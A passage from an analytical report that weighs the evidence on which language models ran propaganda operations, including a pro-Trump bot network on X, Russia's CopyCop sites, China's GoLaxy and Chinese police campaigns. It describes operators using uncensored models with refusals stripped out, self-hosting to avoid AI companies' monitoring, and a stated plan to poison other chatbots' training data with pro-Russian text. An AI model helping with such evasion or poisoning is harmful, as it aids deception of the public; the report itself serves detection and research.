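The network may therefore have used a Llama version of Dolphin, but the evidence points slightly towards Mixtral, the model for which Hartford wrote the instructions. Dolphin is also a candidate for CopyCop's model, but it would be a mistake to treat the X network as a precedent for CopyCop using Llama.

### Self-hosted or rented?

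Linvill and Warren had only public posts and account data to work with, and found nothing that shows where the model ran.

The operators could have rented access to Dolphin. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, lists *Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral 8x7B* (2023) as released on 21 December 2023 and without a provider since 27 May 2025, so someone was presumably selling access to it in mid-2024. Novita AI, another seller of model access, advertised a Dolphin derived from a larger Mixtral model, apparently in the same article that Linvill and Warren cite to explain what Dolphin is.

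They could also have run it themselves. Hartford wrote that a compressed copy of the Mixtral version could run on a desktop graphics card. The network's volume doesn't help decide between this and renting. A thousand replies a day is less than one a minute, and each was only a sentence or two long, so a single machine could probably have kept up, and renting would probably have been cheap.

If the operators rented Dolphin, the company hosting it was probably less likely than OpenAI to object to partisan tweets, but it might still have kept records that could identify the operators.

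### Who was behind it?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Linvill and Warren thought it possible, "if not likely", that the campaign was domestic, because the targets were so specific. A foreign government would have little obvious reason to care about a House primary in Arizona or voter identification in North Carolina. Linvill told Collier more firmly that the operator was "most likely a domestic actor".

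This argument is sensible. Their other argument, that the network was too large and technically demanding for a lone enthusiast, is weaker. The model was free, the operators had copied part of their instructions from a blog, and Collier noted that public tutorials explain how to automate posts on X. The researcher who exposed another pro-Trump bot network on X, covered by the German broadcaster DW, thought it could "easily be the work of just one person". However, the 686 matching profiles do suggest that whoever made them had help or was very patient.

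If the operator was American, the network probably broke no law. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive policy institute, told Collier that federal law doesn't require bots to identify themselves as bots. A political group could also hire a marketing firm to run the accounts without making this obvious in its financial disclosures. So there may never be an indictment or sanctions like those that tied CopyCop's server to the GRU.

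X removed many of the accounts after NBC News asked about them, but did not answer its questions. Linvill and Warren had found no sign in archived data that X had suspended any of the network's accounts before then, although the first post dated from January. Nobody had named Llama, so it isn't surprising that Collier's article doesn't mention Meta. Hartford told Collier he was not surprised that his model was used for deception, and compared language models to knives and chainsaws.

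The people behind the first network may also have run a later one, but nobody has published evidence that the two shared an operator or a model. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* covers a study of more than 1,360 fake accounts, part of the later network that Alethea had investigated. About 80% of them dated from September and October 2024, around the time that Linvill and Warren published their report and X removed the older accounts. The later accounts also praised LaRose, the losing candidate whom the first network had supported in Ohio. But he was still Ohio's secretary of state, so any network that supported the state's Republicans might have praised him. NBC News, in *A MAGA bot network on X is divided over the Trump-Epstein backlash*, called the earlier accounts "a different network".

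## How investigators identified Llama 3 as CopyCop's model, 2025

In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was probably using two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 to write its articles. Recorded Future's analysts had found stray model output in the articles and a login page for a chat program on one of Dougan's domains, and Dougan had twice talked publicly about his AI tools. This is fairly strong evidence that he runs language models on machines he controls. The evidence for Llama 3 is weaker, because only Dougan mentioned Llama, and the analysts settled on the two versions mainly because they are popular.

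### Model output in the articles

In January 2025 CopyCop registered 35 domains for sites posing as American local news outlets. According to Recorded Future, a language model almost certainly rewrote other outlets' stories to produce the articles on these sites. Sites in the network sometimes published the model's replies to its operators by mistake.

One such reply appeared on 19 February 2025, on a site named after Houston's nickname, Bayou City. It described the user's apparent request to have a text rewritten in full detail and formatted as JSON. It also included a warning that the model couldn't visit outside websites and would have to rely on information up to its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023". The analysts' published list of domains includes two similar names but not this one, so readers have to rely on the analysts' attribution of the site to CopyCop.

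JSON is a text format that labels each piece of data, so that a program can put an article's headline and body in the right places on a web page. The operators presumably asked for it because software was posting the articles automatically, which would also explain why nobody noticed that this "article" was a message addressed to the operators.

In another published reply, the model generated a request for more information instead of the JSON, with the explanation that the text was unclear and seemed to mix several topics. The reply identified the model as an AI chatbot but did not include its name.

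These replies prove that a model processed the articles, but not where it ran. Recorded Future took the failures as a sign of a local, uncensored model, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but the operators were careless even before they had their own server. They had left instructions in more than 90 articles by May 2024, when they were probably using OpenAI's models. Any model might also have asked what they wanted if the source text was a jumble, perhaps because their software had copied a web page badly.

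The operators used a model on at least one of their invented stories, as well as on the filler surrounding them. In June 2025, after Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases, two CopyCop sites published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian retaliation, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence. The Silver City News version ended with the model's notes on its rewrite, including the statement that "the tone is objective and factual".

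### A chat program on Dougan's domain

In March 2025 a login page for Open WebUI appeared on a subdomain of DarkPulsar, a domain that Recorded Future connects with Dougan. Open WebUI is a free program that lets users chat with a model they supply, through a ChatGPT-style window in a web browser. It can also send messages to a commercial AI service, so the login page doesn't prove that a local model was running behind it. Recorded Future's analysts said only that it was "likely intended" for self-hosted models.

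The evidence for the connection with Dougan is good. An internet address in Russia almost certainly hosts several of his personal projects, including DarkPulsar. The same address hosts the German edition of Truefact, a fake fact-checking organisation that CopyCop launched in July 2025, and Recorded Future links the address to Clear Story News, one of the network's older sites. Whoever runs DarkPulsar is therefore very probably connected to CopyCop.

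The chat program's purpose is less clear. Recorded Future lists DarkPulsar among registrations "likely tied to Dougan's freelancing projects", and a computer consultant could have set up a private chatbot for a client or for himself. Typing requests into a chat window one at a time would also be a slow way to rewrite thousands of articles.

For a short time in January 2025, DarkPulsar displayed a different login page with the caption "Shining information to websites worldwide, like a pulsar beacon." The caption fits a tool that sends articles to a network of websites better than it fits a private chatbot, which makes a connection with the articles more plausible. The analysts quote the caption without drawing this conclusion, and nobody has published what was behind either login page.

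### The script on French television

In a June 2025 interview with French media, Dougan claimed to use self-hosted models instead of commercial ones, according to Recorded Future. Frames from the interview show a Python script containing a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

If the function does what its name suggests, Dougan controlled a machine that ran language models, whether he owned or rented it, because restarting a program requires control of the machine it runs on. A customer of OpenAI can send another request when the service fails, but can't restart OpenAI's computers.

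The script also matches the login page. Open WebUI began as an interface for Ollama, and people often install the two together. The analysts found an Open WebUI login page from March, and Dougan showed the Ollama script on camera in June. He could have staged the interview, but he is unlikely to have put up a login page three months earlier just to make it convincing.

However, Ollama can run models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, so the script doesn't show which one he used. It also doesn't show that he used the script for CopyCop. The analysts describe only this one function of the program, and the interview is no longer available, so it is hard for others to check what the program did.

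### What Dougan said in Moscow

The name "Llama" comes from remarks Dougan made at a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025. He complained that "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said that Western models had a Western bias and that Russia needed models trained from its own perspective. He had asked the state news agency TASS for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune models "originally trained in the West", and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In Recorded Future's account of his remarks, he doesn't give a version number or size.

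Dougan asked TASS for articles, but Recorded Future presents no evidence that TASS agreed, that he trained a model on them, or that the result was usable. If all of this did happen, CopyCop's current model would be a new one that Dougan had made from a downloaded Llama, and neither of the two published versions would be exactly right.

Recorded Future reports that in January 2025 he also described a plan to "poison" other people's language models by filling the web with pro-Russian text, so that chatbots find it in search results or developers include it in their training data. His complaint about AI that could "amplify Russian news" may have been partly about those chatbots. The speech was therefore only partly about the tools CopyCop uses to write articles.

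Dougan also had reasons to exaggerate. He was speaking in Moscow and wanted help from a state agency, and a plan to retrain a Western model for Russia sounds more impressive than downloading a free model and telling it to slant its output. He may also have valued being known as Russia's AI propagandist. In December 2025 he received a Russian state medal, and the European Union sanctioned him for running the fake sites, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. Both events came months after his statements, so they are only weak evidence of what he wanted at the time.

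He may also enjoy misleading the people who study him. In March 2025, CopyCop's operators registered a domain for a site called "News Guard Parody", which Recorded Future thinks was probably meant to troll the researchers and journalists who cover him. Saying he runs his own models could also help him even if the claim were false, because a commercial AI company might then stop looking for his accounts.

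Dougan was probably telling the truth about having used or tried an uncensored Llama, because it would be a modest thing to lie about. Anyone could download one, and about half of the altered models that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found derive from Llama. If he wanted to boast, he could have claimed to have built a model himself. However, he could have used or tried an uncensored Llama without ever using it for CopyCop's articles.

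The clues bear on the three questions as follows:

| Clue | Was the text machine-written? | Where did the model run? | Which model was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply giving a cutoff, February 2025 | Yes, for that article | No evidence | A date that roughly fits one size of Llama 3 |
| Failed requests for JSON | Yes, for those articles | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Open WebUI login page, March 2025 | No evidence | Probably a machine that Dougan controlled | No evidence |
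| Roundtable remarks, January 2025 | Suggests that he used AI, but not for which articles | Suggests a downloaded model | An "uncensored" Llama |
| Interview and Ollama script, June 2025 | Suggests that he used AI, but not for which articles | Strong evidence of a machine that Dougan controlled | No evidence |

No single clue shows that a Llama on Dougan's machine wrote a CopyCop article. The analysts had to put that together from several pieces.

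### From "Llama" to two models

The analysts narrowed the field in three steps:

1. They took from Dougan's remarks that the model was an uncensored Llama.
2. They compared the leaked cutoff, January 2023, with the dates that Meta gives for its models, and found the closest match in March 2023.
3. They looked for the most popular uncensored versions of the matching model on Hugging Face and in Ollama's own library of models.

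This gave them two models with 8 billion parameters each, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. Dolphin is from the same family as the model that apparently ran the political bots on X in 2024. Eric Hartford, Lucas Atkins and Fernando Fernandes made this version by fine-tuning Llama 3 on data they had filtered to remove "alignment and bias", according to *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b Overview* (2024), a page from a company that hosts it. Lexi's page on Hugging Face says it will be "highly compliant with any requests, even unethical ones".

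The leaked knowledge cutoff is the only published evidence of the model's size. Meta's documentation for Llama 3 gives a cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter model and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Without the leaked date, there would be little reason to think CopyCop used the smaller model. It is cheaper to run, but the GRU was reportedly helping to pay, so cost may have mattered less.

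The two cutoff dates, January 2023 and March 2023, don't match. Recorded Future acknowledges that models can be inexact about their own cutoffs, which could reasonably explain the difference. But if a model can be wrong by two months, it can also be wrong by a year, so a near match is weak evidence of which model it is. Any other model whose training data ended around the start of 2023 would fit just as well.

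A model generates its stated cutoff date from patterns in its training, including any fine-tuning, rather than looking it up. Dolphin's makers started from the base version of Llama 3, which lacks Meta's training for conversation, and did that training themselves. The first Dolphin models imitated a model trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so a Dolphin model could conceivably have learned a date from those answers. Lexi is based on the version Meta had already trained for conversation, so it may have kept more of the behavior Meta trained into it. The two candidates could easily give different dates.

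The analysts could have tested this cheaply, since both models are free, by sending each one several hundred rewriting requests and counting how often it gave January 2023 as its cutoff or replied with a question instead of JSON. A few unaltered models would have provided a comparison. Recorded Future doesn't report running such a test, which might also have checked its theory that removing refusals had made the model clumsy. The company that hosts Dolphin advertises the opposite, that the model "excels at understanding and executing complex instructions", but a seller's description is also weak evidence.

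### How much does popularity prove?

If you know only that somebody uses an uncensored Llama of a certain size, your best guess is the most downloaded one. Dougan probably chose his model the way most people do, by searching for a suitable one and trying something near the top of the list.

But a best guess can still be wrong more often than not. If the two candidates accounted for 40% (an invented figure) of all downloads of uncensored Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and Dougan chose like everyone else, there would be a 40% chance that he picked one of them. Popularity alone would support the word "likely" only if their share were at least 55%. Recorded Future gives no download figures, so readers can't tell whether the two come close to that share.

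The ranking was also from 2025, but Dougan's server reportedly began operating in the summer of 2024. He may have chosen a model that was popular then and kept it, or he may have changed models several times. Operators trying to avoid detection might prefer an obscure model, though nothing about how CopyCop handled its model's output suggests that much care.

### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1?

Recorded Future's report is inconsistent about the base model. Its summary refers to Llama 3, but the detailed discussion refers to Llama 3.1, which is a different model. The discussion gives Llama 3.1's cutoff as March 2023 and describes the two candidates as its most popular uncensored versions.

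Both candidates are based on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Lexi's Hugging Face page lists its base model as Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the conversational version of Llama 3. Dolphin's page lists Llama-3-8B and a date of 20 April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 came out. There is a separate Dolphin model based on Llama 3.1, but the analysts don't list it as a candidate.

The cutoff doesn't fit Llama 3.1 either, since Meta gives December 2023 for that model. The analysts almost certainly meant Llama 3 throughout and wrote "3.1" by mistake. Their link for the March 2023 date leads to Meta's documentation for Llama 3, and their link to Ollama's library is a search for "llama3 uncensored".

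If so, the mistake matters little, because the argument makes sense with "3" in place of "3.1". Llama 3 also fits the timing of the server slightly better, as it was available throughout the summer of 2024. But if the analysts had an unpublished reason to think CopyCop used Llama 3.1, their case would be much weaker, because the leaked date would be eleven months too early and both candidates would be the wrong models.

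### How likely is "likely"?

Recorded Future makes the claim more strongly on some pages than on others, and its strength changes again in the company's publicity. The blog post *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* presents the use of self-hosted, uncensored models as an established fact.

| Where | What it claims | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Report, executive summary | CopyCop uses self-hosted, uncensored models based on Llama 3 | "New evidence", with no probability |
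| Report, key findings | CopyCop uses the two candidates | "Likely" |
| Report, introduction to the network's methods | CopyCop runs an uncensored Llama 3 on its own servers | "Likely" |
| Report, the same sentence | The Llama 3 is one of the two candidates | "Likely" |
| Report, detailed discussion | CopyCop uses self-hosted, uncensored models of some kind | "Very likely" |
| Report, detailed discussion | CopyCop uses one of the two candidates | "Potentially" |
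| Blog post | CopyCop relies on self-hosted, uncensored versions of a popular open-source model | As fact |

The wording about the two candidate models is most cautious in the detailed discussion, which is the only part that explains the reasoning for them. The key findings state a firmer conclusion. They also read as though CopyCop uses both models, while the discussion suggests that it uses one or the other.

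Even the firmer wording leaves plenty of room for doubt. "Very likely" means 80–95%, and "likely" means 55–80%. Suppose that self-hosting is very likely and that, if CopyCop does host its own model, the model is likely to be one of the two. The chance that both claims are true is then:

- at the low end, 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44, or 44%
- at the high end, 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, or 76%

So the full claim could be slightly less likely than not, even if every judgment behind it is sound. That is the chance that CopyCop uses either Dolphin or Lexi. Recorded Future gives no reason to prefer one of them, so an even split would put each at 22–38%, which is too low to name either one as CopyCop's model.

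If the "likely" in the report's key findings already allows for the chance that CopyCop doesn't host its own model, the probability that it hosts one of the two candidates is 55–80%. The introduction to the network's methods suggests that it doesn't allow for this. There, "likely" is applied first to the claim that the operators run an uncensored Llama 3 on their own servers, and then to the claim that this Llama is one of the two candidates. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 30–64%.

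The same introduction also says that the new evidence corroborates The Washington Post's findings about self-hosted servers running an uncensored Llama 3. The Post reported the server but didn't name a model. Someone who read only Recorded Future's report could easily conclude that two separate investigations had identified Llama, when only Recorded Future had.

"Very likely" seems fair for self-hosting, because the Post and the Treasury had described a server with AI tools before Dougan showed the script, and the login page and script fit their accounts well. The conclusion that CopyCop used an uncensored Llama is also reasonable but less certain, because it depends on believing Dougan. The published evidence supports "potentially" better than "likely" for the two candidates.

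### What VIGINUM's report adds

Four months earlier, in May 2025, France's SGDSN had released a long report on the wider operation, Storm-1516. Its agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, examined 77 campaigns that it attributes to Storm-1516, from August 2023 to early March 2025. VIGINUM treats CopyCop as the operation's website network and says that Dougan registers and maintains the sites.

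VIGINUM's work helps with a weak point in Recorded Future's case, which is that Dougan's private AI tools might have nothing to do with CopyCop's articles if he were only its public face. VIGINUM had examined how the operators registered and set up the domains, and it linked at least 293 current and former sites to the network, which grew out of Dougan's personal websites. Someone who maintains the sites could easily connect them to a model on his own machine.

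VIGINUM agrees that the sites mainly carry press articles reworded with generative AI. It also reports that the operators had apparently used AI since at least February 2024 to make fake voices and faces, such as audio clips from August 2024 that implicated Barack Obama in the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. But VIGINUM thinks more than half of the campaigns used people the operators had recruited, as narrators, fake whistleblowers or actors in staged scenes.

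VIGINUM relies on the Post and the Treasury for its account of the AI server. It says the Treasury's statement appears to support the Post's article, but the two may share a source. VIGINUM could not confirm that Khoroshenky, the GRU's Unit 29155 or the CGE directly took part in running Storm-1516. Ukrainian intelligence has since also said that Unit 29155 paid for the network's servers and AI tools, but The Ukrainian Week describes the AI tools as tools for making videos. Evidence that the GRU paid for AI is therefore not necessarily evidence about a language model, although the same machine may also have produced articles.

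VIGINUM's account of the network's AI use doesn't name a model, so the French report can't serve as a second source for the identification. The omission isn't evidence against Llama, since the agency was mainly interested in how false stories spread and who was behind them.

VIGINUM also found that the operators had become more careful since early 2024. They were hiding their servers better and had stopped making mistakes that public reports had pointed out. They were evidently less careful with the text, because the reply with the January 2023 cutoff appeared in February 2025 and the remarks in Silver City News appeared that June.

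### Meta and the altered models

Recorded Future's report includes no comment from Meta. The report advises AI providers to track how foreign influence operations use their products, but Meta can't follow that advice for self-hosted copies of Llama.

Meta's licence limits what people may do with Llama. According to Lexi's page on Hugging Face, the same licence governs Lexi, and users are responsible for whatever they produce with it. Lexi's creator also advises anyone who offers the model as a public service to add their own safeguards first, but a propaganda network working with Russian military intelligence has little reason to follow that advice.

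## Chinese operations and what AI companies can see of local models, 2025 and 2026

CopyCop remains the case with the most evidence, largely because its operators publish long articles without checking them. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports leaked instructions on 50 of the 84 websites it covers. The Chinese operations that came to light in 2025 and 2026 mostly posted short comments from fake accounts, which leave much less text to examine.

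Evidence about the models Chinese operators use has come from the leaked files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company, and from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on secret propaganda work. Both sources suggest that Chinese operators have at least tried open-weight models, but neither connects a published post to one.

### The GoLaxy leak

GoLaxy sells software that tracks what people say online and helps clients steer it. *Outsourcing Influence* (Mareike Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large and crowded Chinese market for such products. In 2016 a government directive made officials at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents", and even courts and hospitals now pay for monitoring. Many vendors also sell systems for managing online commenters, though these systems still rely heavily on people.

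In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein who led the 2023 study) a link to 399 pages in Mandarin. He first took them for spam, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, and Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist he asked for help, was "very skeptical". They came to believe that the pages were GoLaxy's internal files and announced the find that August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) published the files online on 8 September as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

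The files are probably genuine. Reporters reviewed them for The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), which says a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them. Former US officials told the newspaper that American spy agencies had information confirming that GoLaxy worked for Chinese intelligence.

In the files, GoLaxy claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could follow political debates, target individuals and "create high-quality content" in response. The Times couldn't tell from the documents whether the technology could do everything the company promised.

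### What GoLaxy used DeepSeek for

The Record says GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to animate its fake personas, but the firmer evidence is about a different product. The Times reports, citing GoLaxy's website rather than the leaked files, that the company's "public-facing platform" has begun using DeepSeek. Brett Goldstein and Benson also link DeepSeek to the public platform in their Salt Lake Tribune essay. Ohlberg reports GoLaxy's claim that DeepSeek made its monitoring of public opinion more effective. A monitoring tool reads and sorts other people's posts, so the claim isn't evidence that DeepSeek wrote propaganda.

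Brett Goldstein told Iain Thomson of The Register that some of the documents "refer to the company using DeepSeek in this". The company both generated fake profiles and mapped real ones, so it is unclear from his remark which of these tasks involved DeepSeek.

The campaigns in the files also could not have used DeepSeek-R1, the model that Brett Goldstein and Benson name. The campaigns took place between 2020 and the Taiwanese election of 2024, and R1 came out in January 2025, according to the Tennessee Department of Finance and Administration's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. An undated page could still come from the first months of 2025 and describe a newer system.

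The only clue to where the model ran is Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company that invested in GoLaxy in 2021. Brett Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy's public platform "coordinates with" Sugon's supercomputers and R1. If GoLaxy ran R1 on Sugon's machines, that would count as self-hosting. But the phrase could also mean the platform sends requests to DeepSeek's commercial service and uses Sugon's computers for something else, such as processing the 1.8 million WeChat articles GoLaxy claims to collect every day.

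GoLaxy would have had less reason than Dougan to hide from an AI company, because a Chinese provider is unlikely to close the account of a Beijing firm that works for Chinese intelligence. If GoLaxy does host its own model, it may do so to keep its clients' data private.

### The campaigns in the files

According to the documents, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts during China's Covid lockdowns to spread Elon Musk's praise for the government's pandemic policies. It also identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts in the debate over Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and pushed messages that played down opposition to the law. Neither campaign needed a modern language model. The Hong Kong law came two years before ChatGPT, and the Times compares the Facebook accounts to those of Russian troll farms, where people wrote the posts.

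Brett Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy "struck again" before Taiwan's 2024 election, but the details they give support only a weaker claim. In December 2023 the company recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion, and it suggested using bots to spread them. The Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. The documents also contain no examples of a persona's conversations, as Brett Goldstein and Benson acknowledge, so nobody can look for leaked model text or run a statistical test.

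GoLaxy also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. Former US officials told the Times that the government had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

The two Vanderbilt researchers call this kind of propaganda "operational". Ohlberg's more cautious reading fits the evidence better. She writes that the fake accounts in the files are at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing. GoLaxy was apparently short of money and had trouble even creating personas on Facebook.

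GoLaxy told the Times that it was not building a bot network and had done no work related to Hong Kong or any election. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and denied any affiliation with the government, although its chairman is also deputy director of a state research institute. GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website after the Times contacted it. The Times does not quote GoLaxy about DeepSeek.

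### Police reports polished by ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign.

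OpenAI could read these requests, but it knew about the operation only from the user's statements and what it could find online. The user called the work "cyber special operations" and claimed that 300 people in one province took part. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told reporters that the operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). His description is based mostly on the user's figures.

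OpenAI's investigators checked some of the claims against the public internet:

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi had launched a particular hashtag | Small numbers of posts with the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| Operators had built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" website to expose dissidents | A site with that name as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese operation in 2024 |
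| Operators had spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead | News coverage of the rumor from 2023, and an X account that had posted an obituary |
| Operators had made dozens of copies of the dissident Hui Bo's X account | Many lookalike accounts on X |
| Teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | No independent confirmation |

The user's account is fairly credible because some of the matching details were obscure. The user was also writing for colleagues and superiors, whereas Dougan made his claims in public. But officials exaggerate to their superiors too, and a provincial team had reason to make a few trials sound like progress because Beijing is promoting AI across government under an initiative called "AI+".

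Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, could write propaganda, as could R1. YOLOv8 recognizes objects in images and can't generate text. OpenAI says the user's updates mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, but it doesn't say which models were used for which tasks. The teams may have used R1 to write fake comments, or only to summarize what dissidents were saying.

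OpenAI's wording became firmer. In its detailed discussion in February, it wrote that the user "claimed" teams had "experimented" with the three models, and it couldn't confirm the claim. By June it was writing that China's strategy of cyber special operations "emphasizes" locally deployed Chinese models, citing only the February report.

The campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, but that doesn't show that a local model took over. OpenAI's models don't appear to have produced the posts the company found, and one Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. But the cartoons would have needed an image generator, and a person or another company's chatbot could have written the captions. The first version of the hashtag was also unidiomatic Japanese, and the operators later seem to have replaced it with a better one. Whoever wrote the first version apparently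 had no good language model available or didn't use one.

### Phishing and surveillance

OpenAI has mentioned open-weight models in other Chinese cases, but the users wanted them for different work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts whose operators used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. The operators also researched what they could automate with DeepSeek, such as finding targets on web pages and drafting an email to each one.

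OpenAI saw the research but couldn't tell whether the operators built the system or which model they would have used. They may not have planned to host the model themselves, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models.

OpenAI's February 2026 report mentioned earlier Chinese users who had wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media. A monitoring tool can help police find dissidents or help propagandists choose which posts to answer, but it doesn't write anything for the public. An operator may use different models for monitoring and writing, so evidence that someone monitors people with Qwen isn't evidence that they also use it to write posts.

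OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write propaganda. One member called the group's fake accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The group also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI doesn't say which model, if any, the group wanted the system to use.

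### Why use ChatGPT at all?

DeepSeek and Qwen are free to download, but this group and another in the June report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China. The second group was probably a social media team at a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, much like the firms Ohlberg describes. It posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills.

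OpenAI called it "ironic" that the groups used American AI to attack American AI, and said it couldn't determine why they had chosen ChatGPT. Convenience is a plausible reason. The data-center group used ChatGPT to write comments, draw comic strips, edit images, write code for automatic logins and tidy up spreadsheets. Doing all that locally would take several models and someone to maintain them.

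Refusals don't seem to have driven the operators away from ChatGPT either. It refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li, but it did much of the other work the group wanted. Some operators who could easily host their own model evidently see little need to. The group may also have used a local model to write the attacks, in which case OpenAI would have seen only part of its work.

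### The International Burke Institute

Another company report shows that ruling out a commercial service means little. The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website features a "sovereignty index" that favors Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced that the company had banned a group of accounts, very likely Russian, that had promoted the institute on social media. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their origin.

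OpenAI says its models did not generate the articles on the institute's website. It examined 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere on the internet. One was a Cambridge University Press article on Pakistan, which they had credited to the wrong professor. Because copying doesn't require a language model, the copied articles are not evidence that this Russian operation ran its own model, as CopyCop did.

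The site's reports on individual countries are harder to explain, since somebody presumably wrote them for the site. OpenAI's models didn't generate these either. One report calls Germany "she", and the country's name is feminine in Russian. An article elsewhere on the site calls Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI thinks the article was machine-translated. A good current language model would probably have known that the English name is "traffic-light coalition". The mistake looks more like one that basic translation software would make, though a small open-weight model might make it too.

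The reports could therefore have come from Russian writers using a translation program, from another company's chatbot or from a self-hosted model. OpenAI doesn't explain how it checked whether its models had written them. If it searched its records for matching text, it could have missed output that the operators had translated or heavily rewritten. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings in an unsigned statement.

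The case also shows how accounts of an operation can overstate the role of a commercial service. The summary at the top of Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, on the Council on Foreign Relations website, says the operation "used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, complete with papers". According to OpenAI, the operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, replies and channel logos. The article itself more accurately describes AI as a tool for promoting the institute.

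### Why company reports undercount self-hosted models

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes scams and hacking. An operation normally gets into OpenAI's reports by using OpenAI's models, so counting the influence operations in reports like these can't show whether nearly all propagandists use commercial services or many use something else.

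Suppose that 100 influence operations use language models, 50 through commercial services and 50 on their own machines. AI companies catch 40% of the operations that use their services, so they catch 20 of the first group. Five of the self-hosting operations also use a commercial service for minor tasks, and the companies catch two of these. The companies' reports would then describe 22 operations, 20 of which (91%) rely on commercial services, although the true share is 50%. The companies would recognize the other two as self-hosters only if the operators mentioned it.

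These numbers are invented, but the Chinese police case was discovered this way. OpenAI learned about the local models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

AI companies do sometimes notice text that their models didn't generate. In its June report, OpenAI described fake X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they were attacking OpenAI and interacting with accounts that did post ChatGPT's output. OpenAI could much more easily miss an operation that attacked someone else and avoided ChatGPT.

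Sharing records helps when operators move from one commercial service to another. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI could link to one of its own earlier cases. If the operators had moved to a downloaded model, no second company would have had records to compare. Brandt wants AI companies to publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies do, because AI companies see activity that governments and platforms may miss. That would help, but even a complete set of reports would leave out most operations that host their own models.

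OpenAI presents its threat reports as part of a contest between "democratic AI" and authoritarian governments, so it also has an interest in reporting a case in which ChatGPT refuses and Chinese models apparently do the work. It has also published many cases in which ChatGPT did write the propaganda, which is some reassurance that it doesn't select only flattering ones. Its direct observations therefore deserve more trust than its remarks about other companies' models.

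Finding self-hosted operations will depend more on the text they publish. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes tests of whether small models that run on ordinary hardware could maintain fake personas. The personas kept a remarkably stable style, which would help a propagandist sound like the same person every day but could also expose the operation to someone who can see only its posts.

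## Testing the Llama identification on the articles themselves, 2026

Recorded Future identified CopyCop's model from a stray date, the popularity of certain downloads and Dougan's remarks. *Propaganda Forensics* tests that identification on the text of the articles. Benjamin Icard and 14 colleagues in France submitted the paper to a workshop on online abuse in August 2026.

The study leaves little doubt that language models wrote many of CopyCop's French articles. One article opens with the model's notes on ten instructions it had received. The evidence for which model wrote them is much weaker. A rewriting test gave the result expected if a Llama 3 model had written the articles, but it gave the same result for two Mistral models, one of which showed the strongest effect.

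### The two sets of articles

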